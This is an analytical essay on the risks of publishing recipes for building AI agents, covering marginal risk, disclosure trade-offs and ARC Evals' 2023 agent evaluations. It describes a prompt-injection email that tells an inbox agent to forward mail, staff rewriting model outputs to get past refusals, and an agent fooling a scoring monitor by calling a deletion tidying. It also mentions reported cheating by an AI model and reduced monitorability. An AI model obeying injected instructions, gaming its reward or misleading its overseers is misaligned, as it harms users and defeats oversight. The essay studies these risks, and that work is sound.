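# Whether publishing an open protocol for building AI agents reduces or increases risk

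## What an agent recipe contains and what a copier still lacks

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps, with little or no human input between them. Companies and hobbyists have built agents that write software, file expense claims and answer mail. Many publish how they did it. Some release the code with its configuration and prompts, and others release only a written description detailed enough to build from. Anyone can copy what they publish, including people they would not have chosen to help. Whether publishing makes harm more or less likely depends first on what the copier gets from the publication and what they still have to find elsewhere.

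### How the loop runs

A model here means a trained language model, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn incoming text into outgoing text. A model cannot open a mailbox by itself, but it can output a request in an agreed format, which another program, called the scaffold, can read and carry out. The scaffold gives the model tools, memory, prompts and a loop in which it acts and receives the result.

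Take an agent that sorts an inbox. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same cycle serves for mail:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools (list messages, read a message, move a message) and the user's request to sort the inbox.
2. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model, and the model returns a request to list the unread messages.
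3. The scaffold runs that request against the mail server and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The scaffold sends the longer prompt back. The model now returns a request to read the first message, then one to move it to the folder for bills, and so on through the pile.
5. At some point the model returns an ordinary sentence, such as a report that 40 messages are now in their folders, with no tool request. The loop stops and control goes back to the user.

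Bolin calls everything from the user's request to that last sentence a "turn", and notes that one turn may contain hundreds of tool calls.

An ordinary mail filter also moves bills into a folder, but an agent chooses its own next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, separates workflows, in which a programmer fixes the path in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps and tool use. A workflow would classify and move every message, while an agent that meets an unclear one might search for older mail from the same sender or stop to ask the user. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree, which rises with the difficulty of the goal, the complexity of the environment, the ability to adapt and the independence from supervision.

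Writers also disagree about what the scaffold, which many call a harness, includes. In a later post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic uses "harness" for only the instructions and guardrails and counts the tools separately, while Bolin uses it for the loop and the logic that executes the model's requests. The wider sense is more useful for questions about copying because a copier takes all of it at once.

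### What a working agent needs

A recipe is a published protocol for building an agent. It contains enough code, configuration, prompts and instructions for someone else to build the same kind of agent. OpenClaw, a personal agent that anyone can install and modify, is one example. A recipe may also include skill files, which are written instructions that an agent loads to learn how to do a particular job. A skill file for an inbox agent might explain how to tell an invoice from an advertisement that resembles one.

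A recipe is one of five ingredients.

| Ingredient | In the inbox agent | Does a published recipe supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that reads the mail and picks the next step | No; the copier rents one or downloads one |
| Recipe | The loop, the tool descriptions, the prompts, the settings | Yes |
| Money for computation | Fees for each pass through the model, or a machine to run it on | No, though a good recipe lowers the bill |
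| Tools with credentials | Software that can read and move mail, and a login to the account | Often the software; not the login |
| Operational experience | Knowing which mail the agent misfiles, how to notice it and what to change | Only the part the builder wrote down |

*Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes Symphony, a program that OpenAI built to run many coding agents at once. Symphony watches a team's task board, opens a separate workspace for each open task, starts a coding agent there and restarts it if it crashes. OpenAI released the design to the public, and its specification lists the external dependencies a copier would need: a task tracker with a programming interface, a file system, a coding agent that other software can control, and authentication for both the tracker and the agent. The model is not listed separately because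 it comes with the coding agent.

A copier still has to pay for every token (the word fragments in which models read and write), and this expense usually gets too little attention. The loop sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the total amount of text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the inbox agent starts with a prompt of 5,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. After 100 steps the scaffold has sent about 5.5 million tokens in total, and after 200 steps about 21 million. Providers save computation by reusing earlier work when the beginning of a prompt has not changed, and Bolin reports that with this caching the cost of running the model grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation. The saving is lost if the beginning changes, as happened when an early version of Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order.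 Someone who copies today's code gets the fix for that problem.

Copying an agent's software doesn't give the copier permission to use the tools it connects to. Symphony's specification describes a way for an agent to send requests to the task tracker without reading the secret token that authorises them. This is good advice about handling a credential, and a copier can follow it exactly, but the token still has to come from the copier's own account. Similarly, a criminal who wants to run an inbox agent on someone else's mail would get the agent's loop from the recipe but would still need the password.

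Operational experience means what a builder learns by running agents: which failures occur, how to notice them and what to change. Some of it gets into recipes. frantic.im's *Building Symphony*, by the engineer who built the program, lists details that took the team several attempts to find. One is a limit on how long the model may continue in one conversation before the scaffold starts a fresh one, since an old conversation can keep it going in circles. But the same engineer also stress-tested Symphony on a bare to-do application that had not been prepared for agents, and reports "total chaos", as parallel agents broke one another's work and got stuck resolving the conflicts. The orchestrator ran fine, but the application lacked the automated tests, guardrails and code base arranged for agents that OpenAI's own team had put in place before Symphony existed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases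 Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear* also names that groundwork as a prerequisite for teams that adopt the program. With it in place, Kotliarskyi and colleagues say, some OpenAI teams merged six times as many code changes within three weeks. That is the company's own count, and the number of changes is a poor measure of their worth, but a copier who starts from the specification alone has no reason to expect even that increase.

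### Weights, code and specifications

People use the word "open" for publications that hand over very different things.

Open weights, the first row of the table, are model parameters that anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Agent Protocols Tech Tree* lists powerful open-weight models that run on a user's own machine as one reason no company or government is in charge of agents as a whole. It compares agents to calculus, a technique people can learn, rather than to a service that somebody runs, like Uber.

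Open-source scaffold code is the program around the model. One example is the command-line version of Codex. OpenAI publishes its code, but in ordinary use Codex still sends each step of the loop to a model on a provider's servers, so the provider can refuse a request or close an account even when the user has the whole scaffold. Bolin also points out that the user can set the address to which Codex sends its prompts, and that any service with the same interface will work. Someone who combines open code with open weights can therefore run the complete loop without a provider.

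An open written specification contains no running program. Symphony is essentially a single text file, published with a sample implementation. The programmer Simon Willison describes Attractor, a coding agent that the security company StrongDM published as a repository of three text files and no code. The engineer behind Symphony places a specification somewhere between an idea and a finished product. Symphony's idea fits in one sentence (keep an agent running for every open task), but the engineer thinks that sentence has too little detail to build usable software from. The specification adds the edge cases and design choices, and lets the reader choose the programming language.

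For anyone who has a capable coding agent, a good specification is now close to being code. A few years ago, a programmer would have needed weeks to turn one into working software. Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that Codex wrote a working version of Symphony from its specification in a single attempt and later succeeded in five more programming languages. The team used these versions to find ambiguities in the text. Kotliarskyi and colleagues are describing their own company's product, and the team revised the specification until the exercise went well. Still, StrongDM lists versions of Attractor that other people have built in Ruby, Python and other languages, so outsiders can also turn a specification into a working program.

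### Recipes and communication protocols

The word "protocol" can mean two things here. A laboratory protocol is a set of instructions, and a recipe for agents is a protocol in that sense. Engineers more often mean a communication protocol, which is a shared format that programs use to exchange messages. Web browsers and web servers rely on one, but reading a web page doesn't teach anyone how to build a browser.

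The best-known example for agents is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024 and later donated to the Linux Foundation. *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Olvera, 2025) explains that online services had each offered their own interface to other software, so developers had to build the connections one at a time. With MCP, a mail company can write one connector, and any agent that supports the format can then list, read and move messages through it. The format doesn't include a loop, prompts or a way to tell which messages are bills, so it makes the tools row of the table easier to fill but supplies nothing for the recipe row.

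The Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced in July that its main software kits were getting close to half a billion downloads a month. That figure includes automated installations, and even without them it would measure how widely agents and tools share a format, not how many people can build a good agent.

A communication protocol brings its own dangers, because a copied agent can inherit weaknesses from its connections even when the recipe is sound. Samuel Colvin, a volunteer maintainer of MCP's Python software, told Olvera that the protocol's designers could have been more deliberate about authentication, the check that a request comes from someone entitled to make it, and many connectors were slow to add it. Codex confines its own command tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, but does not extend the sandbox to tools that arrive through MCP.

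### Misuse, accidents and faster progress

Shavit and colleagues distinguish three ways an agent can go wrong: someone can use it for a harmful purpose (abuse), it can do its task badly or harmfully (failure), or it can have a flaw that lets an attacker take it over (vulnerability). To assess publication, it makes sense to group these by who copies the recipe, and to add a harm that can occur even when every agent behaves well.

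**Deliberate misuse** means a copier uses the agent to do harm. The loop that sorts an inbox can also search a stolen one for bank statements and password resets, and unlike a person, it doesn't slow down after the first thousand messages.

**Accidents caused by careless copiers** include both failures and vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's example of prompt injection, which fits the inbox agent, an incoming email contains an instruction to ignore all previous orders and forward the last ten messages to a stranger, and a vulnerable model complies. Whether the attack succeeds depends partly on settings that a recipe may leave to the copier. Symphony's specification requires no set policy on approvals or sandboxing, and its example of a "high-trust" set-up approves every command and file change automatically. That may be reasonable in a closed workspace with good tests, but it is a poor idea on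 a laptop with a mail account and saved passwords. Shavit and colleagues divide responsibility among the developer of the model, the deployer who builds and operates the system on top of it, and the user who sets the goal, any of whom might catch a mistake. A hobbyist who installs a recipe at home is both deployer and user, which leaves one fewer person to catch it.

**Faster general progress in agent capability** is the least visible of the harms. While building a coding agent, Anthropic found that its model made mistakes with relative file paths after the agent had changed folders, and that the mistakes stopped when the tool accepted only full paths. Publishing a small fix like this improves every coding agent whose builder reads about it, including those built by rival laboratories and hobbyists. Many builders would call that a benefit, but it is a harm in the view of those who think agents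 are already improving faster than anyone's ability to oversee them.

People disagree about whether publishing an agent recipe raises or lowers risk overall because the recipe reaches attackers, careless copiers, defenders and safety researchers alike, and nobody can observe what would have happened if it had stayed private. Those who think bad actors could have built the agent anyway see mostly the gains in scrutiny and defence, while those who think bad actors needed the recipe see mostly the harm.

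## How to judge the risk that publication adds

Added risk is the expected harm if a builder publishes a protocol, minus the expected harm if the builder keeps it private. Much of the literature calls this marginal risk. A negative figure means that publication prevents more harm than it causes. At least one of the two amounts is always an estimate.

The risk that publication adds depends on both how a recipe could be misused and what would have happened without it. A criminal who searches a stolen mailbox with a published inbox agent might otherwise have built that agent from a different recipe, or typed "bank" into the mailbox's own search bar. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from biology: open language models can produce accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but anyone can also find that information on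 the internet.

Publishing a protocol can add risk even when similar ones are already available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions that must hold for a second dangerous model to add no misuse. Bad actors must know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. The paper calls the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. The same doubts apply to protocols, since a criminal may never have heard of an obscure framework that would meet their needs but may well install a famous one. Accidents need separate treatment because they tend to increase with the number of people exposed, whatever else is available.

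The difference also has to be measured in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### What attackers and defenders each get

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) separates how much a publication helps attackers from how much it helps defenders.

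Attackers gain little from publication if they would have had the knowledge anyway. They may work it out themselves or get it from one another, and the basic agent loop is easy to get either way. Shevlane and Dafoe refuse to count the possibility that another group will soon publish the same thing, though researchers often cite it. They want a researcher to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

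Attackers also gain little from published knowledge unless they can find it, understand it and apply it. Applying it may take resources that the publication doesn't provide. An agent recipe, for example, doesn't give them a model, money or a password. Some defensive knowledge is useful to attackers too. If a recipe describes the filter that catches malicious instructions in incoming mail, an attacker can work out how to word a message that gets past it.

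Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to have found it themselves. Who they are depends on what is published. A new insight mainly helps experts who nearly had it already, while code helps people who could not have written it. Since 2020, coding agents that turn a specification into a working program have probably extended the zone to less skilled people, because the reader no longer has to be a programmer. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security says in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* that one reason to hold a finding back is that it is hard to discover and easy to reproduce. That describes a set of prompts and limits that took a team months to find and that anyone can copy in a minute, but not the agent loop, which isn't hard to discover.

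The effect of publication on defenders also depends on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe add three factors that decide whether defenders can turn that knowledge into protection. For example, a published inbox agent might forward private mail whenever an incoming message contains an instruction to do so.

- Resources: publication helps if more people start working on the problem. A popular project may attract dozens of volunteers, and an unpopular one nobody.
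- An available fix: making the agent ask its user before it forwards anything is a small change that would stop most of the damage. If the real weakness is that the model believes whatever it reads, the recipe's publisher can't repair it.
- Spread: a company that runs the agent as a web service can change it for everyone in an afternoon. Ten thousand home installations need ten thousand people to update.

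These factors explain why computer security researchers usually disclose the flaws they find. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Other people would probably have found the flaw anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a researcher who in 2003 published a way to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, one building at a time, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Instructions for building a uranium centrifuge are even less useful to defenders, since they don't help anyone build a better bunker against nuclear weapons.

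Both sides of the argument over OpenAI's staged release of its GPT-2 model in 2019 borrowed terms from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that computer security's conclusions carry over to AI, because AI misuse often exploits social habits instead of code. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Detection is a limited defence, because attackers can train their systems against the detector, and running one on every telephone call would amount to surveillance. The defenders are also often large technology companies, which are well placed to make the discovery without anyone publishing it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does net harm to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often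 than in computer security.

Agent recipes fall between the two fields. A tool with overly broad permissions is an ordinary software flaw, so the case for disclosure applies almost unchanged. That case barely applies to an agent that exploits the trust of ten thousand pensioners by writing them friendly letters. Because a single recipe can produce both problems, a rule copied directly from either field will be partly wrong.

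### From open weights to scaffolds

Kapoor and colleagues offer a six-step procedure for estimating the added risk of open-weight models, one kind of misuse at a time. Most of it works for scaffolds, but the assessor has to look for different things.

| Step | For open weights | For a scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Also which model they would run in the scaffold, and which accounts they can get into |
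| 2. Existing risk | What attackers do without open models | What attackers do with the scaffolds already public |
| 3. Existing defences | Spam filters, laws, removal of harmful content | The same, plus the model provider's refusals and account closures if the attacker rents the model |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | Comparison with closed models and older tools | The same model in the new scaffold and in the best public one |
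| 5. Ease of new defences | How defences can adapt to copies nobody can withdraw | The same, though some users will install later fixes |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | How capabilities and costs will develop | Also how the scaffold will perform with models that do not exist yet |

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. On their own, those six could not show that open models had added risk, though being incomplete did not make them wrong. Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases and got opposite results. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. That judgement dates from February 2024, when they knew of no successful malicious use of that kind, and is too old to rely on now. They judged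 the added risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models made the images much easier to produce and defending against them seemed hard.

A scaffold's risk depends on the model that runs in it. A scaffold that is harmless with this year's models may be dangerous with next year's, even if its publisher never changes it. The model also determines which existing defences remain, especially refusals. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 a set of tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and it refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Publishing the same scaffold therefore adds more risk where a capable open-weight model is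 available, though the scaffold's publisher may have had nothing to do with the model.

The evidence in step 4 can come from an experiment. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace et al. (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in fields including biology and hacking, then compared it with open and closed models. The trained model did worse than OpenAI's closed o3. Compared with other open models, it "may marginally increase biological capabilities". They concluded that releasing gpt-oss would do limited new harm. A scaffold's publisher could run an equivalent test by changing the scaffold while keeping the model fixed.

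A capability test alone does not estimate harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes getting closer to an estimate by taking a concrete scenario, such as ransomware against a small company, and estimating each stage of the attack for criminals without AI and then with it. A companion method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes its starting figures from historical rates and case studies and then has experts review them. To check that one reviewer was reading the estimates, the team falsified three of the twelve it sent him. The method is less suited to cases where an AI system escapes human control, because there is no historical rate to start from.

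Kapoor and colleagues warn that their steps do not settle whether to release anything. The steps do not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers. They also cover only intentional misuse, and leaving out people who copy a protocol carelessly is a serious gap for agents. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss accidents in an appendix, where they note that accidents differ from misuse in an important way, because other researchers can repair the technology after publication if it is at fault. If a protocol has been widely copied, one repair may prevent the same accident in thousands of places.

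### An example with invented numbers

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose ten thousand people build agents from a published protocol. Some are new builders, who would not have built an agent without it, and the rest would have used another framework. Of the new builders, 1% deliberately cause 100 units of harm each, and 5% accidentally cause 2 units each. Of those who would have used another framework, 5% would also have caused accidents, but fixes shared through the protocol prevent half of those accidents.

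| | 9,000 would have used another framework | 9,900 would have used another framework |
|---|---|---|
| New builders | 1,000 | 100 |
| Deliberate harm they add | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 1 × 100 = 100 |
| Harm from accidents they add | 50 × 2 = 100 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Harm from accidents that the others would have caused | 450 × 2 = 900 | 495 × 2 = 990 |
| Harm that the shared fixes prevent | 900 ÷ 2 = 450 | 990 ÷ 2 = 495 |
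| **Added risk** | 1,000 + 100 − 450 = **+650** | 100 + 10 − 495 = **−385** |

Whether publication increases or reduces expected harm depends on a single assumption about how many of the people who copy the protocol would have built an agent anyway. Each person who would not have built one adds 1.1 units of expected harm, and each of the others reduces it by 0.05, so one new builder cancels the reduction from 22 others. Publication therefore reduces expected harm only if more than about 95.7% of copiers would have built an agent anyway, and download counts don't measure that percentage.

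The calculation also assumes that the recipe doesn't make malicious people among the 9,900 more effective. Suppose 1% of the 9,900 are malicious too, and those 99 people would do 9,900 units of harm without the recipe. If the recipe is no better than what they would have used, they do the same harm either way, and it cancels out of the subtraction. But if the recipe makes them 4% more effective, it adds 396 units, and the −385 becomes +11. A better recipe prevents more accidents but is also more useful to criminals, who do much more harm than accidents to begin with. Letting the new builders benefit from the accident fixes as well makes little difference, since it only lowers the +650 to +600.

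The example leaves out everything useful that ten thousand agents might do. Shevlane and Dafoe say that a publication can harm security and still be worthwhile for its other benefits.

### Compared with what?

Builders who "would have used another framework anyway" could do so only because somebody published that framework. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this kind of reasoning because every publisher can use it. Suppose that without any public frameworks, only half of the ten thousand builders would have built an agent. Publication as a general practice then adds 5,000 builders, who cause 5,500 units of harm, while the fixes prevent 250 units among the other 5,000. The practice adds a net 5,250 units of harm, even if publishing the latest recipe, taken alone, removes 385.

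AI companies face the same choice of baseline with their models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes two baselines, a world without modern AI and the riskiest models already available. The second makes almost any new model look safe, even though the total danger may gradually rise. Companies are inconsistent about which one they use. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging each open-weight release against the one before it, which it calls a slippery slope.

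The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* goes further and attacks the concept of marginal risk itself. If a laboratory has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, a second laboratory's equal carelessness does not excuse it. A commenter on the post gave an example in which the total risk is very high but the marginal risk is small. In the example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superhuman AI, and the first such system built has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The overall chance of catastrophe is about 89% with three developers and about 86% with two, so the third adds less than three percentage points.

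The marginal figure is still useful, though this is a good argument against using it as an excuse. Someone deciding whether to publish one recipe needs to know what that recipe will change, and Williams and colleagues consider the general approach sensible, partly because absolute risk is hard to measure. A platform or government that sets a rule for all recipes needs the field-wide figure. A publisher who reports only the marginal figure of −385 should at least say that it depends on everyone else's recipes staying public.

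### A recipe cannot be recalled

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't close an open one. Some of them work at Z.AI, which releases open-weight models, so the point comes partly from within the open-weight industry. The same is true of a published protocol. The publisher can delete the repository, but anyone who has a copy can still pass it on.

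A later fix can still reach people who update. Tse and colleagues say the same of models, but note that downstream developers must choose to adopt the fix. How far it spreads depends on what the publisher released. An installed program may update automatically, but a program that a coding agent built from a specification is separate software, and correcting the specification does not change it. Criminals can also install an update that makes the agent more reliable and skip one that makes it ask for permission. Updates can therefore reduce accidents but do much less to prevent deliberate misuse.

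Because publication is permanent, waiting can be valuable. In the invented example, suppose the publisher thinks there is a 30% chance that publishing adds 650 units of harm and a 70% chance that it removes 385. Publishing today would remove 74.5 units on average. If three months of study would show which figure is right, the publisher could wait and publish only in the good case, which would remove 269.5 units on average. The gain from waiting shrinks with every accident that the recipe would have prevented in those three months. It disappears if the publisher learns nothing from the study, which may well happen because the best evidence about who copies a recipe comes from publishing it.

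### The most optimistic publisher decides

In the discussion so far, one team decides whether to publish. But often several teams have much the same recipe, and any one of them can publish it. Suppose the true number in the invented example is 9,000 and ten teams each estimate it. Even if nine get it right and keep the recipe private, the tenth will publish it if its estimate is 9,900.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named the problem and gave it a simple model. An action has a true value V, which is negative if the action does harm. Each of N people estimates V with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one person wrongly acts is

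P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose an action is harmful, with a true value of V = −1, and each person takes it if they estimate that V is positive. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one person acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that somebody does is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, and their estimates are correct on average. But the highest estimate determines whether the action is taken, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. If the action is good, having more people able to take it is harmless or even helpful, because somebody will probably take it when the others are too cautious.

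Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people pool their information before deciding, but sharing the details of a dangerous recipe may itself be the disclosure in dispute. They also suggest that people raise their own threshold for acting. In one version of the model, the best rule for a group of four is for each member to act only when the estimated value is above 1, which is one standard deviation of the error. People can also hold a vote, or imagine how one would go, and respect the result. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause work on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety together.

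People can also defer to an existing institution, but builders of agents have little to defer to. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly, and scaffolds get less attention than models. *Build-and-Find* (2026), a paper on evaluating code bases that agents manage, includes a checklist with a question about safeguards for releasing risky "data or models". The paper answers "not applicable" because its release consists of benchmark material and harness code. That is probably fair for a benchmark, but someone publishing a far more dangerous scaffold could give the same answer.

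Critics think Bostrom and colleagues are too hard on people who act alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites their admission that history does not clearly support more conformity. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that the curse is not an inherent flaw of collective action. Bostrom and colleagues partly agree, since people in their model can avoid most of the loss by allowing for the curse.

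"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" says the curse is most worrying where no strong habit of caution counteracts it. Computer science seems to lack such a habit. Brent Hecht, a Northwestern professor who wants researchers to discuss the harms of their work, told Axios that a core principle of the field has been "that openness is a fundamental good". If a team considering publishing an agent protocol knows that several others have withheld a similar one, it should treat their decisions as evidence that its own estimate is too optimistic, but often it can't know that those teams exist.

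## The argument that sharing agent designs makes AI safer

In the summer of 2023, ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, had to decide how much to publish about some agents it had built. Its best guess was that publishing more would lower the risk from AI, but it withheld much of the detail anyway. The dispute over that decision seems to be the first public one about whether to publish agent designs.

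### What ARC Evals left out

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes four agents that combined GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude with scaffolds the researchers wrote. The researchers wanted to know how close such agents were to earning money, buying computing power and copying themselves to new machines without human help. Each agent attempted 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file system to stealing a student's university login with a fraudulent email. The student had agreed to take part, and staff intercepted the emails. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. While attempting the fraud, one agent researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing login page and then got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web host's site.

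The first published version left out the complete transcripts of these attempts and the more detailed accounts of what the agents did well and badly. ARC Evals also reported only how many of the four agents completed each task. That made it harder to rank the models, which mattered to anyone worried that AI companies would compete for the best score on a test of dangerous abilities.

Much of the detail was minor. For example, GPT-4 kept trying to use a file-summarising command on web addresses, so the team added a sentence to the prompt saying that this did not work. Another builder would have to discover this by watching an agent fail.

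ARC Evals gave its reasons in a separate post. The group thought that fuller publication would do little to advance dangerous capabilities and that most people with a stake in the decision would have approved of it. But some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns, staff opinions varied, and there had been little public discussion. The group therefore chose caution "for the time being" and invited safety researchers to ask for the unpublished material. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a similar approach to people whose own estimate favours acting when others' estimates do not.

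ARC Evals later relaxed the redactions. The January 2024 version prints the agents' full prompts, including a line saying that the ultimate goal is to "gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible". It links to transcripts and describes how staff got past the models' refusals by rewriting the models' own sentences. Kinniment and colleagues still withheld the code.

### The link to Auto-GPT

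ARC Evals had a particular reason to be careful, because its work had already inspired somebody to build an agent. In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's tests and risks, which described ARC Evals' early experiments. At the end of that month a game designer, Toran Bruce Richards, released Auto-GPT, a program that let GPT-4 set itself tasks and carry them out toward a goal. Richards told ARC Evals in writing that the description had inspired him.

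ARC Evals thought that someone would soon have made a similar program anyway. It pointed to LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, which other people had developed independently before ARC Evals published anything. Other evidence supports this view. Willison remarked in April 2023 that new packages of this kind were coming out every few days, and Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, had GPT-4 write most of what he needed for a similar agent, BabyAGI. Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept the defence that somebody else was about to publish the same thing, but their objection does not apply to LangChain, which already existed.

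A description inspired Richards, and cutting transcripts from a later report could not have prevented that. To prevent it, OpenAI would have had to conceal that anyone had tested GPT-4 as an agent, and governments would not have heard of the tests either. The immediate damage was also slight. In *On AutoGPT*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) looked for anything the program had accomplished and found almost nothing beyond some market research. The program lost focus, left tasks unfinished and got stuck in loops. But it reached first place on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and got a great many people working on agents.

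### Readable steps

For the case in favour of sharing, ARC Evals referred readers to an essay by Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. Christiano was not a neutral judge, since he had encouraged the testing project from the start and co-written the report, but he wrote the essay in his own name. He defended publishing test tasks, results, discussions of where agents fail, and small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from the results. He said he would strongly discourage anyone from trying to improve agents for the sake of safety. His defence therefore does not extend to publishing a complete, polished protocol for building agents, though some of his premises apply to that too.

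One of these premises concerns whether to reach a given level of ability by training a larger model or by putting a smaller one into a scaffold that divides the work into steps. Christiano thought the scaffold was safer. When an inbox agent asks to read a message and then asks to move it to the bills folder, its user can follow what it is doing. If a large model did all the sorting internally, the user would see only the result.

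Christiano also thought that an agent of this kind could choose each step because a person would consider it sensible, so nobody would have to give it a score to maximise. Scores can lead to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. For example, an inbox agent trained to reduce the number of unread messages could mark them all as read. Christiano expected agents to reach human-level usefulness before any serious reward hacking appeared. He also expected smaller models to carry less risk of deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training only because that serves some other goal.

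The comparison assumes equal ability, which publishing a scaffold doesn't preserve. Someone who downloads a better scaffold will usually run it with the best model they can afford and get a more capable agent. Publication makes the world safer by this route only if better scaffolds lead developers to train smaller models than they otherwise would. One reader of the essay made the related point that companies were going to rely on agents without any encouragement.

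Another reader predicted that the readable steps would not last. He expected companies to train agents end to end, letting a model attempt whole tasks and adjusting its weights according to how well it did. The model would then do more of its planning internally. He also doubted that dividing up the work helped much, since Auto-GPT didn't work and he knew of no fair example in which handing out sub-tasks beat a well-written prompt. Someone cited Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, which did worse when its makers removed parts of the scaffold. He accepted the example but guessed that OpenAI would solve the same problem mostly by training.

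Christiano replied by predicting that models would gain more and more from writing out their reasoning and using tools rather than answering immediately. He expected even agents trained end to end to keep breaking tasks into pieces that at least looked comprehensible. He gave only a 50% chance that passing sub-tasks to fresh copies of the model would help as obviously as written reasoning did.

A comparison in ARC Evals' own tests partly supports the critic. ARC Evals reports that the released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than a pre-release version in nearly the same scaffold. OpenAI had trained the released version further to be helpful and harmless, not specifically to be a better agent. The released version could also take in a longer text at once, which may account for part of the difference. But further training can evidently make an agent more capable while its visible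 steps stay the same.

### Reward hacking and monitorability in 2026

By 2026, agents had much the same outward form Christiano had expected. Codex still works through a loop of written requests and results, which users can read to check what it did.

Christiano's expectation about reward hacking has held up less well. In June 2026 METR published a post on cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model that cheats on a test gets credit for a task it hasn't done in the intended way, which Christiano hoped wouldn't happen until agents were about as useful as people. His defenders can point out that he gave an order of events but no date, and that agents were already doing a good deal of paid programming work by then. That may defend his prediction, but it does less to defend his reasoning. He expected little reward hacking because nobody would need to give agents measurable goals, but any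 developer who trains them on automatically scored tasks gives them such goals, however readable the scaffold is.

A scaffold can even create the problem by itself. In 2023 a reader who largely agreed with Christiano described an agent that sends every proposed action to a second model for a score. If the builder sets the agent up to get as many actions accepted as possible, it may exploit the second model's mistakes. For example, an agent managing an inbox might get permission to delete a message by describing the deletion as tidying.

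Testing Christiano's claim about two agents of equal ability would require comparing Sol with an equally capable agent made from a smaller model and a more elaborate scaffold. METR's post is about Sol, so Sol's cheating doesn't show that Christiano was wrong. The post is better evidence about the path developers took, which was to keep training stronger models. Anyone who publishes a scaffold now has to assume that people will run it with those models.

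OpenAI's September 2026 statement about its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, bears on the same premise. The company acknowledged reduced monitorability, meaning that people and programs watching the model find it harder to tell what it is doing. Christiano's critic had predicted in 2023 that written reasoning would become a less faithful account of how models reach their answers. Christiano agreed for questions of any fixed difficulty, since a stronger model can answer them without writing anything down, but he thought harder problems would still require written steps.

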